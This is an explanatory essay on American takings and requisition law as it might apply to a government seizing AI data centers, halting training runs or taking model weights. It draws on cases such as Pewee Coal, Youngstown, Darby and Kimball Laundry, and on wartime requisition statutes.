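# Takings, compensation and requisition when governments commandeer AI compute or model weights

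## What a taking is and what governments might take from an AI developer

A taking, in American constitutional law, is a government's acquisition of private property, or an interference with it so severe that the law treats it as an acquisition. The Fifth Amendment to the United States Constitution permits takings but requires the government to pay for them. Many other countries reach a similar result by statute, often through requisition, the compulsory acquisition of goods, premises or services, usually in war or emergency, on terms set by the statute. Most of this law developed around land, crops, ships, mines and factories. It now matters to AI developers because a government that thought an AI system dangerous, or badly wanted one for itself, could act against the machines, the work done on them or the finished system.

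A government might respond to an emergency in any of three ways that American law treats quite differently, though each might cost an AI developer a great deal. It could seize a data center for 90 days and run its own programs there. It could issue a stop order, which requires the developer to halt a training run but lets it keep its equipment. Or it could take custody of a model's weights, either by copying them or by removing every copy so that the developer can no longer use its own model.

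### The assets and their owners

Compute means the chips, servers, buildings and power that developers use to train and run AI models. In a large data center, thousands of specialized chips work together on one problem, and they earn money for their owner only while they run. If a government takes over a data center for 90 days and returns it undamaged, the owner has still lost 90 days of the chips' short commercial life.

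A training run is the computation in which those chips repeatedly adjust a model's numbers until the model performs well on the material it learns from. It can last for months. Developers save copies of the unfinished model along the way, so a halted run can usually resume. But the developer permanently loses time, the cost of idle equipment and perhaps its lead over a rival.

Model weights are the numbers that come out of training and determine how the model behaves. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run the model on suitable hardware. Copying them leaves the original in place, which makes it hard to apply rules that judges wrote for land and goods. The developer's legal claim to them is also less secure than ownership of land. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that weights come from a mathematical process with no human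 author, so copyright does not fit them, and that patents cover only some AI inventions. That leaves trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information only while it stays secret.

These things may have different owners. The developer normally holds the rights in the weights, but it may rent its computing from a cloud company. The cloud company may in turn lease the chips from a finance company that has borrowed against them. Customers also hold contracts for service. Justia's *Just Compensation*, an annotated guide to the case law, includes leases, liens, contract rights and trade secrets among the interests for which the government may have to pay, so in principle several of these parties could claim compensation for the same seizure.

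Lenders have a helpful precedent. When a shipbuilder defaulted and the government took title to its unfinished boats, suppliers with liens on those boats could recover whatever the liens had been worth. Some lessees can recover too. When the government requisitioned all the electricity that a power company could generate from its canal, it cut off a paper company that had a right to draw part of the water. The paper company won compensation. But when the government requisitioned a steel manufacturer's entire output, the Supreme Court held that frustrating a private contract for that steel was not a taking.

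A developer that leases identified racks of servers for two years looks like the paper company. A developer that has bought a quantity of computing hours, which the cloud company may supply from any machine, looks more like the steel buyer. It might recover nothing from the government, even if the seizure wrecked its training run, and would have to rely on its contract with the cloud company. The developer's nationality also matters. According to Justia, the Constitution does not forbid the confiscation of enemy property, and other foreigners can invoke the Fifth Amendment only once they have entered the country and developed substantial connections with it.

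### Seizure

The Fifth Amendment ends with the Takings Clause: "nor shall private property be taken for public use, without just compensation." The Supreme Court said in 1960 that the clause is meant to keep the government from forcing a few people to bear burdens that the public as a whole should bear.

The "public use" requirement seldom prevents a taking. Parks and railway tracks are the textbook examples, and servers that run a national cyber defense would surely qualify. Giving the servers to a rival company would look less like a public use, but in *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) the Supreme Court allowed a city to take homes for a redevelopment plan that involved private developers. The campaign group Americans for Prosperity objects in *Supreme Court protects private property rights against uncompensated trespasses* that a public use is very hard to find in such cases, but *Kelo*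 remains the law.

A takings claim depends heavily on whether the government has seized property or only restricted its use. A seizure is a physical taking, and the government must pay for what it takes, however good its reasons. In *Loretto v. Teleprompter Manhattan CATV Corp.* (1982), a New York law required a landlord to allow a cable television box on the roof of an apartment building. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, regardless of how much the public gained or how little the landlord lost.

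A taking does not require the government to acquire title or hold the property permanently. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a California regulation letting union organizers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year, was a physical taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the rule covers possession without title, and that the length of an occupation affects only the compensation owed. By that reasoning, 90 days of exclusive government control over a data center would also be a taking.

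The government's duty to pay also covers movable property, such as servers. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015, text on FindLaw) concerned a Depression-era program that required raisin growers to set aside part of their crop for the government without payment, 47 percent in one season and 30 percent in the next. Marvin and Laura Horne refused and turned away the government's trucks. They were fined the raisins' market value, about $480,000, plus a penalty of just over $200,000. Eight justices agreed that the government has the same duty to pay when it takes a car as when it takes a home.

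Two arguments that the government lost in *Horne* could come up again in a dispute over compute. The first was that it had not really taken the growers' raisins, because they kept a right to any net proceeds from the sale. The Court held that such proceeds count toward the compensation owed but do not undo the taking. A court would presumably say the same about a promise to share the revenue from seized servers. The second argument was that growers who disliked the program could grow something else. The Court held that permission to sell raisins is not a special benefit for which the government can demand part of the crop. It distinguished *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which makers of hazardous pesticides had given the government trade secrets in exchange for a license to sell. It is unclear whether a court would treat an advanced AI model more like raisins or more like hazardous pesticides.

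The duty to pay for physical takings has limits. In *Cedar Point*, the U.S. Supreme Court said that isolated trespasses, entries that the common law has always allowed, and most health and safety inspections are not takings. An official who walks through a data center to check its safeguards would therefore not be taking property. Musser adds that the government does not have to pay for some takings in response to emergencies, and suggests that it might try to extend that principle to AI, but does not predict that courts would agree.

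### Restriction

A stop order limits what the owner may do without giving the government any servers or files. Until the 20th century, American courts would not have regarded such a limit as a taking. But in *Pennsylvania Coal Co. v. Mahon* (1922), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that goes "too far" is a taking, now called a regulatory taking. Courts have spent the century since then working out what counts as too far.

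In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation normally requires payment if it removes all economically beneficial use of land. The state law in that case had stopped a landowner from building on two beachfront lots. A developer under a stop order would struggle to use this rule because its chips can still do other work. It could try to define the property narrowly, as the unfinished model alone, but the Court in *Lucas* warned owners of personal property, as opposed to land, that new regulation might make their property worthless. Musser notes that judges have disagreed over whether the rule applies to anything except land.

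Most restrictions therefore go to the *Penn Central* test, named after a 1978 case over New York City's refusal to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider the rule's economic impact, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations on which the owner invested, and the character of the government's act. There is no set formula for weighing these factors, and Musser says the meaning of the third is often mysterious. A developer ordered to stop training could easily show a heavy economic impact. It would be harder to show that its expectations were reasonable, since the government could answer that anyone who builds a technology its own makers call dangerous should expect regulation.

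The gap between the two sets of rules can look arbitrary. Roberts conceded in *Horne* that seizing raisins and limiting their production might cost a grower the same amount, but said that means matter under the Constitution as well as ends. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, found it baffling that the Hornes objected to giving up raisins when they accepted that the government could have banned their sale without automatically owing anything. For AI, the rules give an official who wants to limit spending an odd incentive to switch a data center off for 90 days rather than occupy it, even if occupying it would do more good.

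Taking custody of weights doesn't fit neatly into either category. Agents who carry away the only drives that hold a model have clearly seized property, but if they just copy the files, they take no object and the developer can go on using its model. Musser regards the physical-taking rules as largely irrelevant to trade secrets, so on his view a case of pure copying would be judged under the total-loss rule or *Penn Central*. The argument for total loss would be much stronger if the copy leaked, because the weights would no longer be secret.

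### How much, and when

Courts measure compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. The owner is ordinarily owed the property's market value at the time of the taking, meaning the price on which a willing buyer and a willing seller would agree. If a seized data center enabled the government to stop an attack on the power grid, its owner could not claim a share of the damage avoided. The government also does not always have to pay for a price increase it caused. Justia cites a case in which the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a tugboat's owner was not entitled to a price that the government's own wartime needs had sharply inflated. The government could make the same argument against an owner of scarce AI chips if its emergency buying had driven up their price.

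Under the owner's-loss rule, a government that copied a model's weights, kept them secret and never competed with the developer could argue that the developer had lost nothing and was owed nothing. It could cite a 2003 Supreme Court decision about a Washington State program. The state required lawyers to place certain client funds, which could not have earned the client any net interest, in a pooled account whose interest paid for legal aid. The Court held that even if the state had taken the clients' interest, the clients had lost nothing, so just compensation was zero. The developer could reply that in an earlier case about a similar program, the Court found value in the mere right to possess and control such interest. Justia describes the two decisions as in tension.

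Developers would also have trouble recovering every loss that a seizure causes. Compensation generally excludes indirect losses that the property's market value does not reflect. It also excludes an owner's speculative plans, which is a problem for a company whose worth rests on products that do not exist yet. The rules for temporary seizures, which come from wartime cases about a warehouse and a laundry, are more generous. Market value may also be hard to determine for weights that nobody has ever sold. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Pung v. Isabella County* (2026), a dispute over a family home that a Michigan county had auctioned for unpaid tax, Justice Samuel Alito called market value the default measure when a government takes property for public use. He also repeated the Court's older view that other measures are available when market value is too difficult to find or would produce manifest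 injustice.

Compensation usually comes after the taking. In a planned acquisition, the government goes to court and the court sets a price. In an emergency, the government can act first and leave the owner to sue. Chief Justice Roberts restated the general rule in *Knick v. Township of Scott, Pennsylvania* (2019), a U.S. Supreme Court case about public access to a small family graveyard. The owner's right to payment arises at the moment of the taking, but courts will not block the government's action merely because it has not paid, as long as the owner has some way to obtain the money afterwards.

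An owner can seek compensation from the federal government under the Tucker Act of 1887 by suing for money in the Court of Federal Claims, which is known as a Tucker Act claim. If the owner wins, it also receives an amount to make up for the delay, but the compensation the Constitution requires does not include its lawyers' fees. Because the owner can sue for payment afterward, a lack of budgeted money does not legally prevent the government from seizing a data center immediately, though it may make officials less willing to do so if they know the government will have to pay later.

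### Authority and payment

Whether the government had the power to seize property and whether it owes money for it are separate legal questions, though people often confuse them. A lawful seizure still requires payment. An owner who claims that a seizure was unlawful usually wants a court order ending it rather than compensation, and *Knick* does not bar such an order. The hard question is whether the government must pay for a taking it had no right to carry out when the damage has already been done.

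The Supreme Court left this open in 1952, when it struck down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. The fullest recent answer is the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024). In September 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention halted evictions across the country to slow the spread of COVID-19. The order and its extensions lasted for most of a year, until the Supreme Court indicated that the agency had almost certainly exceeded its powers. In July 2021, a month before that ruling, a group of landlords filed a Tucker Act claim because they could not evict tenants who had stopped paying rent. The government argued that the order could not be a taking because it was unauthorized.

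The court disagreed by two votes to one. Judge Sharon Prost wrote that a taking must be "authorized", but that an unlawful act can still meet this requirement. It is normally enough that officials acted within the general scope of their duties, for instance in a good-faith attempt to carry out a statute, and that Congress had not expressly forbidden what they did. The majority also held that a ban on evictions could count as a physical taking because it deprives owners of the right to exclude others. On the same reasoning, an order that forbade a cloud company to disconnect a particular user might also qualify.

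The exceptions could hurt an AI company. The Federal Circuit discussed an old case in which an army general seized a company's property, although Congress had given that power only to the Secretary of War. The government owed nothing for the period before the Secretary approved the seizure. If Congress authorized one cabinet secretary to seize compute and a different official seized it first, the owner might have a very strong claim to get its data center back but a weak claim to compensation for the days it lost.

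Judge Timothy Dyk dissented, arguing that only Congress can commit public money, so an official who exceeds a statute cannot make the government owe compensation. In his view, the owner's remedy is to have the act stopped. *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), written for a landlords' trade association, reports that Dyk put the potential liability at more than $50 billion. The full court refused to rehear the case by seven votes to three. An opinion attached to that refusal, in the Federal Circuit's *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. US* (2025), described both readings of "authorized" as reasonable and requested guidance from the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court gave none because the government let its deadline to appeal pass in November 2025.

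*Darby* therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims, where an AI developer would have to sue. But the developer could wait years for compensation. In May 2026, more than five and a half years after the first order, the landlords still faced a choice between trials over compensation and a negotiated deal, according to Hoodline's *Dallas Landlord Leads Billion Dollar Showdown Over COVID Eviction Ban* (2026).

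## The seizure of coal mines in 1943 and steel mills in 1952

Governments that seize a working business usually want it to keep running, so they tend to leave its managers and staff in place. The United States did this with most of its coal mines in 1943 and most of its steel mills in 1952, both times because of a threatened strike. The coal case is the best guide to who bears the losses of a business under federal control. In the steel case, the owners got a court to stop an unlawful seizure, so they didn't have to sue for money afterward.

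### Who bore the coal mine's losses

On May 1, 1943, President Franklin Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of the Interior to take possession of coal mines where miners had gone on strike or were threatening to. The Secretary seized most of the country's mines that day. One of them belonged to the Pewee Coal Company, and the government held it until October 12.

The government kept the mines' own officials in charge but made them agree to act as its agents. Every mine had to fly the American flag and put up placards reading "United States Property!", and the government told miners that digging coal was now a public duty.

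Pewee's mine had an operating loss of $36,128.96 during those five and a half months, and the company sued for the whole amount. The Court of Claims agreed that there had been a taking but awarded only $2,241.26, about 6 percent of the loss. It attributed that part to government operation because Pewee had paid higher wages to comply with an order of the War Labor Board, which handled wartime pay disputes. Only the government appealed the award.

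In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), all nine justices agreed that the government had taken the mine. Justice Hugo Black refused to assume that a seizure announced so formally was a sham. If the government put a federal manager over an AI developer, it would therefore find it hard to argue that no taking had occurred just because the same people were still doing the same work.

The justices split over compensation. Black, writing for four of them, reasoned that a government that takes over a business becomes its proprietor, so it keeps the profits and bears the losses unless it has agreed otherwise with the owner. He thought it irrelevant that Pewee might have lost even more without the takeover. He also treated these losses as separate from the usual compensation for temporary possession, which is the reasonable value of the property's use.

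Justice Stanley Reed supplied the fifth vote for the award but rejected Black's reasoning. He warned of disastrous consequences if the government had to cover the losses of every railroad or coal mine it took over in an emergency, since some had been losing money for years. In his view, the government owed only for losses it had caused, either by keeping open a business that would otherwise have shut or by making its losses worse. The wage increase met this test because Pewee had no legal or business need to pay it. The other four justices would have awarded nothing because they saw no evidence that the mine had any rental value or that the government had cost the company any money.

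Because Pewee had not appealed, the Supreme Court never had to decide who should bear the other $33,887.70. Black's reasoning suggests that the government should have borne it, while Reed's suggests that it probably should not have. Under a rule the Supreme Court stated in 1977, when no opinion has a majority, lower courts generally follow the narrowest one that supports the result, which here is probably Reed's. The small award is therefore a better guide than Black's broad language to what a loss-making company can count on recovering. Pewee took eight years to secure even that award, and it was still pressing other Fifth Amendment claims until the Court of Claims disposed of them in *Pewee Coal Company v. United States* (1958).

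### Why the steel companies did not have to wait for money

The steelworkers' union called a national strike for April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. A few hours before the strike was due to start, President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. The Secretary told the company presidents to serve as operating managers for the United States.

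Under Truman's order, unless the Secretary directed otherwise, the companies would keep collecting and spending money in their own names and could still pay dividends and interest. But the Secretary would set the terms of employment, and the order promised no compensation. If the Secretary had raised wages, the companies would have had to pay the increase first and then argue, as Pewee had, that the government should reimburse them.

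The companies obeyed under protest and asked a court to end the seizure. Courts usually deny such requests if the owner can sue for money afterward, and the government argued that the companies could recover full compensation in the Court of Claims if the seizure turned out to be unlawful.

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court refused to make the steel companies rely on a later suit for compensation (Black, 1952). It reasoned that earlier decisions cast doubt on whether an owner could recover anything in the Court of Claims for an unlawful taking, and that seizing a going business was bound to cause many kinds of damage that would be difficult or impossible to measure. The Court then held that neither a statute nor the Constitution gave Truman the power to seize the mills.

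An AI developer could make the second argument at least as well as a steel company, because it is hard to put a price on losing a three-month lead over a rival, or on the risk that a secret will leak while strangers have access to it. But an injunction may not come quickly enough. The trial court in the steel case ordered the seizure to stop on April 30, and an appeals court suspended that order the same day. The Supreme Court ruled extraordinarily fast, on June 2, but that was still 55 days after the seizure began, which would be most of a 90-day seizure of a data center.

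No court decided whether the government owed the steel companies anything for the 55 days it held their mills. Justice William Douglas came closest in a separate opinion. He argued that only Congress can authorize a seizure because only Congress can raise the money to pay for it, although Congress could approve a president's seizure afterward. His argument treats the duty to pay as a reason to deny the president the power to seize, but leaves open who should cover the damage if the president seizes property anyway.

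### Unlawful but authorized

The doubt Black mentioned comes from the rule that a taking must be authorized, which stops officials from creating debts that Congress never agreed to pay.

*Hooe v. United States* (1910) shows how harsh the rule can be. A federal agency rented all of a building except the basement for $4,000 a year, but used the basement too. The owners asked for $6,000 for the whole building. Congress provided $4,500 and specified that this was full compensation. The agency kept using the basement, the owners sued for the difference, and the Supreme Court held that they could not recover it.

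If "authorized" meant "lawful", owners could not claim compensation in the cases where the government had behaved worst. The Federal Circuit avoided this in *Darby*, the eviction case, by comparing the government to an employer, who can be liable for mistakes employees make in the course of their jobs. The eviction ban came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), whose job was to prevent the spread of disease between states. Government lawyers had spent months defending the agency's reading of its statute, and three Supreme Court justices had found merit in it. Congress had also extended the ban for a month.

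The court relied partly on a 19th-century case about a dam. Congress had authorized the Secretary of War to take the land marked on a survey, and the owner alleged that the Secretary had taken land outside the survey. The Supreme Court held that the government would have to pay for that land too, because the Secretary had honestly tried to do what Congress wanted.

The outcome is different if Congress has made clear that it does not want the taking. The Federal Circuit pointed to two cases that the owners lost. In one, Congress had twice rejected the expansion of a military base. In the other, a statute appeared to allow a taking only in a war or special emergency, and there was neither.

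In 1947, Congress voted down a proposal to let the government seize businesses in emergency labor disputes. That vote helped the steel companies get the seizure stopped, but under the test in *Darby* it might also have defeated a claim for compensation. An AI developer could face the same problem if Congress rejected a bill to allow the seizure of AI companies and a president then seized one anyway.

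Judge Dyk's dissent, reprinted in the Solicitor General's *Application for a Further Extension of Time* (2025), argued that the landlords should have lost even under the majority's test. The CDC's statute was 76 years old, and the agency had mostly used it for quarantine and isolation. He could not see how an unprecedented ban on evictions fell within the agency's normal duties. An agency that seized a data center under an old statute written for another purpose would be open to the same objection. Dyk also predicted that the greater risk of liability would deter government programs.

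The *Darby* litigation has since turned to how much the government owes. The landlords' lawyer, John McDermott, described one difficulty in the trade publication Multifamily Dive. The two sides had to discuss how long after the ban ended to keep counting lost rent, because courts were so backed up that landlords could wait months for a hearing. An AI developer would raise a similar point about the time needed to restart a training run after the government returned its data center.

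The likely payment is far below the $50 billion that Dyk feared. Casey (2026), in *Landlords want $1.5 billion bailout from federal government over lost pandemic payments*, reported in May that more than 1,500 owners had joined the suit, including one who had lost over $14.5 million. By the end of August there were 2,633 claims, according to Multifamily Dive, and McDermott expected the government to pay about $1 billion, although plaintiffs had sought $26 billion in earlier complaints. Groz (2026), in *Trump's Planned Landlord Bailout Would Funnel Billions to Private Equity*, described a settlement in August as "highly likely" and found that large asset managers and private equity firms stood to gain the most.

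One reason for the gap is that landlords had to join the suit by August 2026, and most never did. A government that seized AI data centers could not expect the same discount, because it would be dealing with a few large owners, all with lawyers and a great deal to recover.

Another possible reason is that Congress had already provided about $46.5 billion in rental assistance. Tenants' advocates told Casey that this money had paid landlords, while landlords complained that it arrived slowly and never covered their losses. The Federal Circuit remarked that if the aid had reached landlords with unpaid rent, they might have had little left to sue over. A government worried about later claims could reduce them by paying people early.

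### What the requisition statutes allow

A statute that clearly permits a seizure removes most of the doubt about authorization and can also get the owner paid sooner. Congress has passed several such statutes since 1940, and two of the four below are still in force.

| Statute | What the president may take, and when | Payment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requisition act of October 1941 | Military equipment and supplies, and the machinery and materials needed to make or run them, if the need is immediate and no other means of getting them on fair terms remains | The president sets a price. An owner who rejects it receives 50 percent and can sue for more | Lapsed after the Second World War |
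| Selective Service Act of 1948, section 18 | A plant, mine or other facility whose operator fails to fill a government order for defense goods | Fair and just compensation for the goods, and rent for the facility. No fixed share in advance | In force |
| Defense Production Act of 1950, title II | Equipment, supplies and materials needed for national defense, on conditions like those of 1941. Land and buildings through a court | For requisitioned goods, an owner who rejects the president's price receives 75 percent and can sue for more | Lapsed in 1953 |
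| Communications Act of 1934, section 706 | Radio stations in a proclaimed emergency, and wire communication facilities in a war or threat of war | The president certifies an amount to Congress. An owner who rejects it receives 75 percent and can sue for more | In force |

The advance payments could matter a great deal to a company with debts. Suppose the government seized a data center for 90 days and valued its use at $400 million, while the owner valued it at $700 million. Under a 75 percent rule, the owner would receive $300 million and could sue for the rest. Under the 1941 act, it would receive $200 million. Without such a statute, it might have to borrow for years while its case went through the courts. Payments under section 706, however, have to wait for Congress to appropriate the money.

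The two lapsed statutes would have suited a seizure of AI chips fairly well, since a court could easily have regarded chips used for military work as equipment or machinery. It is less clear that they would have covered model weights, because the lawmakers of 1941 and 1950 were thinking of physical goods. When title II of the Defense Production Act lapsed, the government lost the act's general power to requisition equipment but kept the power to issue priority orders.

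The surviving power in the Selective Service Act is narrower. The government must first order goods whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or for the country's atomic energy program. It can seize the company's facility only if the company refuses the order or fails to fill it properly. A data center is a facility, but the statute covers the production of "articles or materials", and renting out computing time looks more like a service. The government might argue that a trained model is an article. If a court agreed, the government could order a copy of the weights and take over the data center if the developer refused. Otherwise, the government could not use the statute against an AI company.

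Section 706 covers the equipment used to send communications, such as a data center's network connections. Applying it to the chips that train a model would be hard to justify, and the weights themselves are not communications equipment. The section also allows the president to close a facility, but its payment clause mentions only use or control. An owner whose facility was merely closed might have to seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment instead.

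Governments can easily neglect the conditions in these statutes in an emergency. In the steel case, the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either of the two seizure statutes then available. It dismissed the court procedure in the Defense Production Act as "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Justice Harold Burton stressed in his concurrence in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer* that Congress had given the president at least two procedures for this kind of emergency. After *Darby*, skipping such a procedure could also harm the owner, because a court that read the conditions as a deliberate limit set by Congress might hold that the seizure was unauthorized and that the government owed nothing.

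### An AI developer under a federal manager

Suppose the government lawfully takes control of an AI developer for three months, appoints a federal manager and asks the staff to carry on. The company was already losing $1 billion a month because it spent more on computing than it earned. The manager moves chips from paying customers to defense work, and the loss rises to $1.4 billion a month.

Under Black's reasoning, the government would bear the whole $4.2 billion because it was running the business. Under Reed's, it would owe only the $1.2 billion that its own decisions had added. Pewee sued only for its operating losses, but the developer might do better to claim the rental value of its computers, since Black and Reed both started from the value of the property's use and there is an active market in computing time.

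A coal mine is an imperfect comparison because a mine that loses money for five months gains little from what it spent, while much of an AI developer's spending goes into training models that it expects to sell later. *Pewee* does not settle how to treat those training costs. If the staff finished a valuable model while the federal manager was in charge, the government could argue that the costs were an investment and not a loss. The developer could reply that, on Black's view, whoever bears the costs also gets the benefits, so the government cannot claim the model and still make the developer pay for training it.

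The government and the developer could avoid much of the argument by signing an agreement on the first day of the seizure. Black accepted that an owner and the government may divide profits and losses however they like, and that such an agreement can be implied as well as written. A developer that cooperated silently might later have to deny that it had agreed to bear its own losses. Obeying under protest, as the steel companies did, would be safer.

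The staff of a seized AI company could also leave. A seizure gives the government control of a company's property, but the Thirteenth Amendment bans involuntary servitude, so the government could not simply order a civilian engineer to stay. It has more power over organized strikes. In 1947, the Supreme Court upheld contempt fines against the miners' union and its leader for a strike in mines that the government had seized the year before. That power would be little help if researchers resigned one at a time to join a rival, and the government could end up with the chips and the weights but without the people who knew how to improve the model.

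Whether the government would have to pay the developer for the lost staff depends on what it had seized. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), which the Federal Circuit discussed in *Darby*, the government took some land, which hurt the owners' business. The Supreme Court refused compensation for the business because the government had taken only the land. If the government seized a developer's data center and its best researchers then left, the developer probably wouldn't be compensated for losing them.

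If the government had taken over the company itself, as it took over Pewee's mine, the developer would have a better claim. Reed's rule covers extra losses caused by government operation, which could include losses from mass resignations. But the developer would have to prove that employees left because of the seizure rather than for higher pay at a competitor.

A federal manager might try to prevent the resignations by offering large retention bonuses, which would closely resemble the extra wages in Pewee's case. If the company paid them only because the government instructed it to, it could recover them even under Reed's narrower rule.

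## The price of temporary use in the wartime laundry and warehouse cases

When the government takes property temporarily, courts usually award the owner the rent a willing tenant would have paid for that period. But a business that has to leave its premises at short notice, and expects to return, loses more than a landlord who rents out an empty building. Two cases from the Second World War settled how much of that extra loss the government must cover.

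### Moving out of a warehouse

In 1928, General Motors leased a one-story warehouse in Chicago for twenty years and fitted it out to store and distribute car parts. In June 1942, the government took the 93,000 square feet the company was still using, for a term of just over a year. General Motors had eleven days to move its stock and tear out its bins.

At the trial over compensation, the government's expert valued the space at 35 cents per square foot a year. General Motors' experts said 43 cents, about what the company paid its landlord. The jury chose roughly 40 cents and awarded $38,597.86. The judge had excluded evidence that the move cost the company more than $46,000 and that it lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. The company still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year.

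In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), Justice Owen Roberts wrote that the trial judge had valued a long lease of an empty warehouse, when the government had taken a short sublease of a full one. The tenant had to clear out, stay responsible for the lease and come back later, so the judge should have asked what such a tenant would charge a temporary occupier. Roberts worried that the government could otherwise take any building for a month at a time, with options to renew, and pay ordinary rent while the owner lost many times as much.

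Moving costs therefore count, but only as evidence of the rent both sides would have agreed on. The owner can't recover any part that a reasonable subtenant would have refused to cover. General Motors could, however, claim the value of its fixtures on top of the rent, because it had owned and lost them. The Court excluded any loss of goodwill, meaning the value of customers' loyalty.

A developer that had leased a hall of servers for two years would be in a similar position. It would have to save its unfinished models, copy out its data, find other machines and adapt its software to them. A court might have real subleases for comparison. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported in December 2026 that some developers may have committed to more servers than they could use. But a company with spare servers would presumably accept a lower rent than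 one that had to stop work to make room.

Tenants receive less compensation when their leases would expire before the government's term ends. In *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to count such tenants' moving costs and limited their compensation to the value of the time left on their leases, minus the rent they had agreed to pay. One tenant got nothing because its lease terminated if the government condemned the building.

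Suppose the government takes a data center for 90 days, and the two developers who share it each spend $5 million on moving out. If one has two years left on its lease and the other has 60 days, only the first can use that expense to argue for a higher rent.

Short notice periods could cause a similar problem. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) described a contract for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 that either side could end with 90 days' notice. If the government seized computing power rented on such terms, it could argue that the tenant never had a secure right to more than 90 days. The tenant could reply that its lease had years to run unless one side gave notice.

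### The laundry's customers

In November 1942, the Army took over the Kimball Laundry's plant in Omaha, Nebraska, to do laundry for its personnel. Three brothers ran the family company, and one of them stayed on as operating manager, along with most of the 180 employees. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving its customers. The Army renewed its term every year and returned the plant in March 1946.

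A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year, or $252,000 in total, plus $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear and tear. The family said that this left out a large loss, because its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its hold on those customers' business, had become worthless during three and a half years of closure.

In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court first approved rent as the measure of compensation. The company had asked instead for the drop in the plant's market value between the day the Army took it and the day the Army returned it. The Court rejected that measure, noting that an owner whose property held its value would often receive nothing.

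The same measure, the fall in the property's value, could leave an owner of AI chips uncompensated in a rising market. The rent for Nvidia's B200 chip rose from $6.38 to $8.92 an hour in three months of 2026, according to the Chinese financial news report *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (中财网, 2026). If resale prices had risen too, an owner who lost its chips for those three months would have had no fall in value to claim for.

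The justices then held, by five votes to four, that the Army also had to pay for whatever the trade routes were worth during its stay. This was surprising because the government usually owes nothing for goodwill when it takes business premises permanently, since the owner can carry on elsewhere and keep its customers.

Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that the Kimball family's laundry company could do nothing "but wait." The family would get their plant back, but they didn't know when. If they bought another, they might end up with two laundries and too little work for both. They also couldn't sensibly sell a customer list that they would soon need again.

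Justice William Douglas, dissenting, objected that the Army had neither needed nor used the trade routes. He also accused the majority of abandoning what the Court had said about goodwill in the General Motors case. Frankfurter answered with the usual rule that compensation depends on the owner's loss. A developer could use Frankfurter's reasoning if the government seized its data center for military work and left its commercial customers without service.

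The developer would need good evidence of goodwill, because a court assumes that buildings and machines are worth something but requires the owner to prove that goodwill exists. The Kimball company valued its physical property at about $650,000 and earned about $39,000 a year, a return of 6 percent. The government argued that this was no more than a normal return on the plant, so there was no goodwill to pay for. But the government's own experts had valued the plant at around $450,000, which made the return about 9 percent and weakened the argument. An owner who claims a high value for its machines to get a high rent can undermine its claim for lost customers by lowering its apparent rate of return.

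Timing could hurt an AI company more than it hurt the laundry. The U.S. Supreme Court suggested valuing the laundry's trade routes by the profit they would probably have added while the Army was in the plant, a period of more than three years. In a 90-day seizure, a customer who switched to a rival in the first week might stay away for years, and nearly all of the loss would fall after the period the formula covers. Frankfurter offered the formula only as an illustration, so a developer could ask for more, but it would have to persuade a court to go further than the Supreme Court did in *Kimball Laundry*.

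A large cloud company might not have a claim for lost customers. The laundry won because it couldn't serve anyone without its one plant. If the government took one of a company's thirty data centers, the company could move customers to the other twenty-nine, provided they had room.

### The paper company and the steel buyer

The government pays rent to whoever had the right to use the property. In a data center, that party can be hard to identify because the company that runs the chips may have promised most of their output to others. In two cases arising from the First World War, the Supreme Court distinguished losses the government must compensate from those it need not, allowing compensation for a paper company but not for a steel buyer.

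The Niagara Falls Power Company had a canal that could carry 10,000 cubic feet of water per second. The International Paper Company had a right to 730 cubic feet per second, which it used to run a mill. In December 1917, the Secretary of War requisitioned all the electricity that the canal could produce. The power company gave up any claim to compensation in return for permission to keep selling its power to buyers on a government list. The paper company wasn't on the list, and the Secretary's representative wrote that the order was meant to cut it off. Its mill went without water from February 7 to November 30, 1918, which cost it $304,685.36 in overhead.

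In the U.S. Supreme Court's *International Paper Company v. United States* (1931), the government argued that it had taken electricity, not water, and that the Secretary might have lacked the authority to take anything. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected both arguments, though three justices disagreed. The mill had lost all its water, and Holmes couldn't see what more the government could have done to take the use of it. He also noted that the government hadn't questioned the Secretary's authority until payment was due.

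Omnia Commercial Company had a contract to buy steel plate from the Allegheny Steel Company for less than the market price. In October 1917, the government requisitioned Allegheny's entire output for 1918. It told Allegheny not to carry out the contract and threatened to take over the plant if it tried. Omnia said it had lost $990,000.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnia Commercial Company, Inc., v. United States* (1923), Justice George Sutherland agreed that Omnia's contract with Allegheny was property but held that the government had ended it without taking it. He reasoned that if Allegheny had failed to deliver, the government would have enforced the requisition statute, not Omnia's contract. If the government had failed to pay, Allegheny would have claimed just compensation, not the contract price. Sutherland also worried that Omnia's theory would have made the government liable for an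 "appalling number" of contracts, since it had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war.

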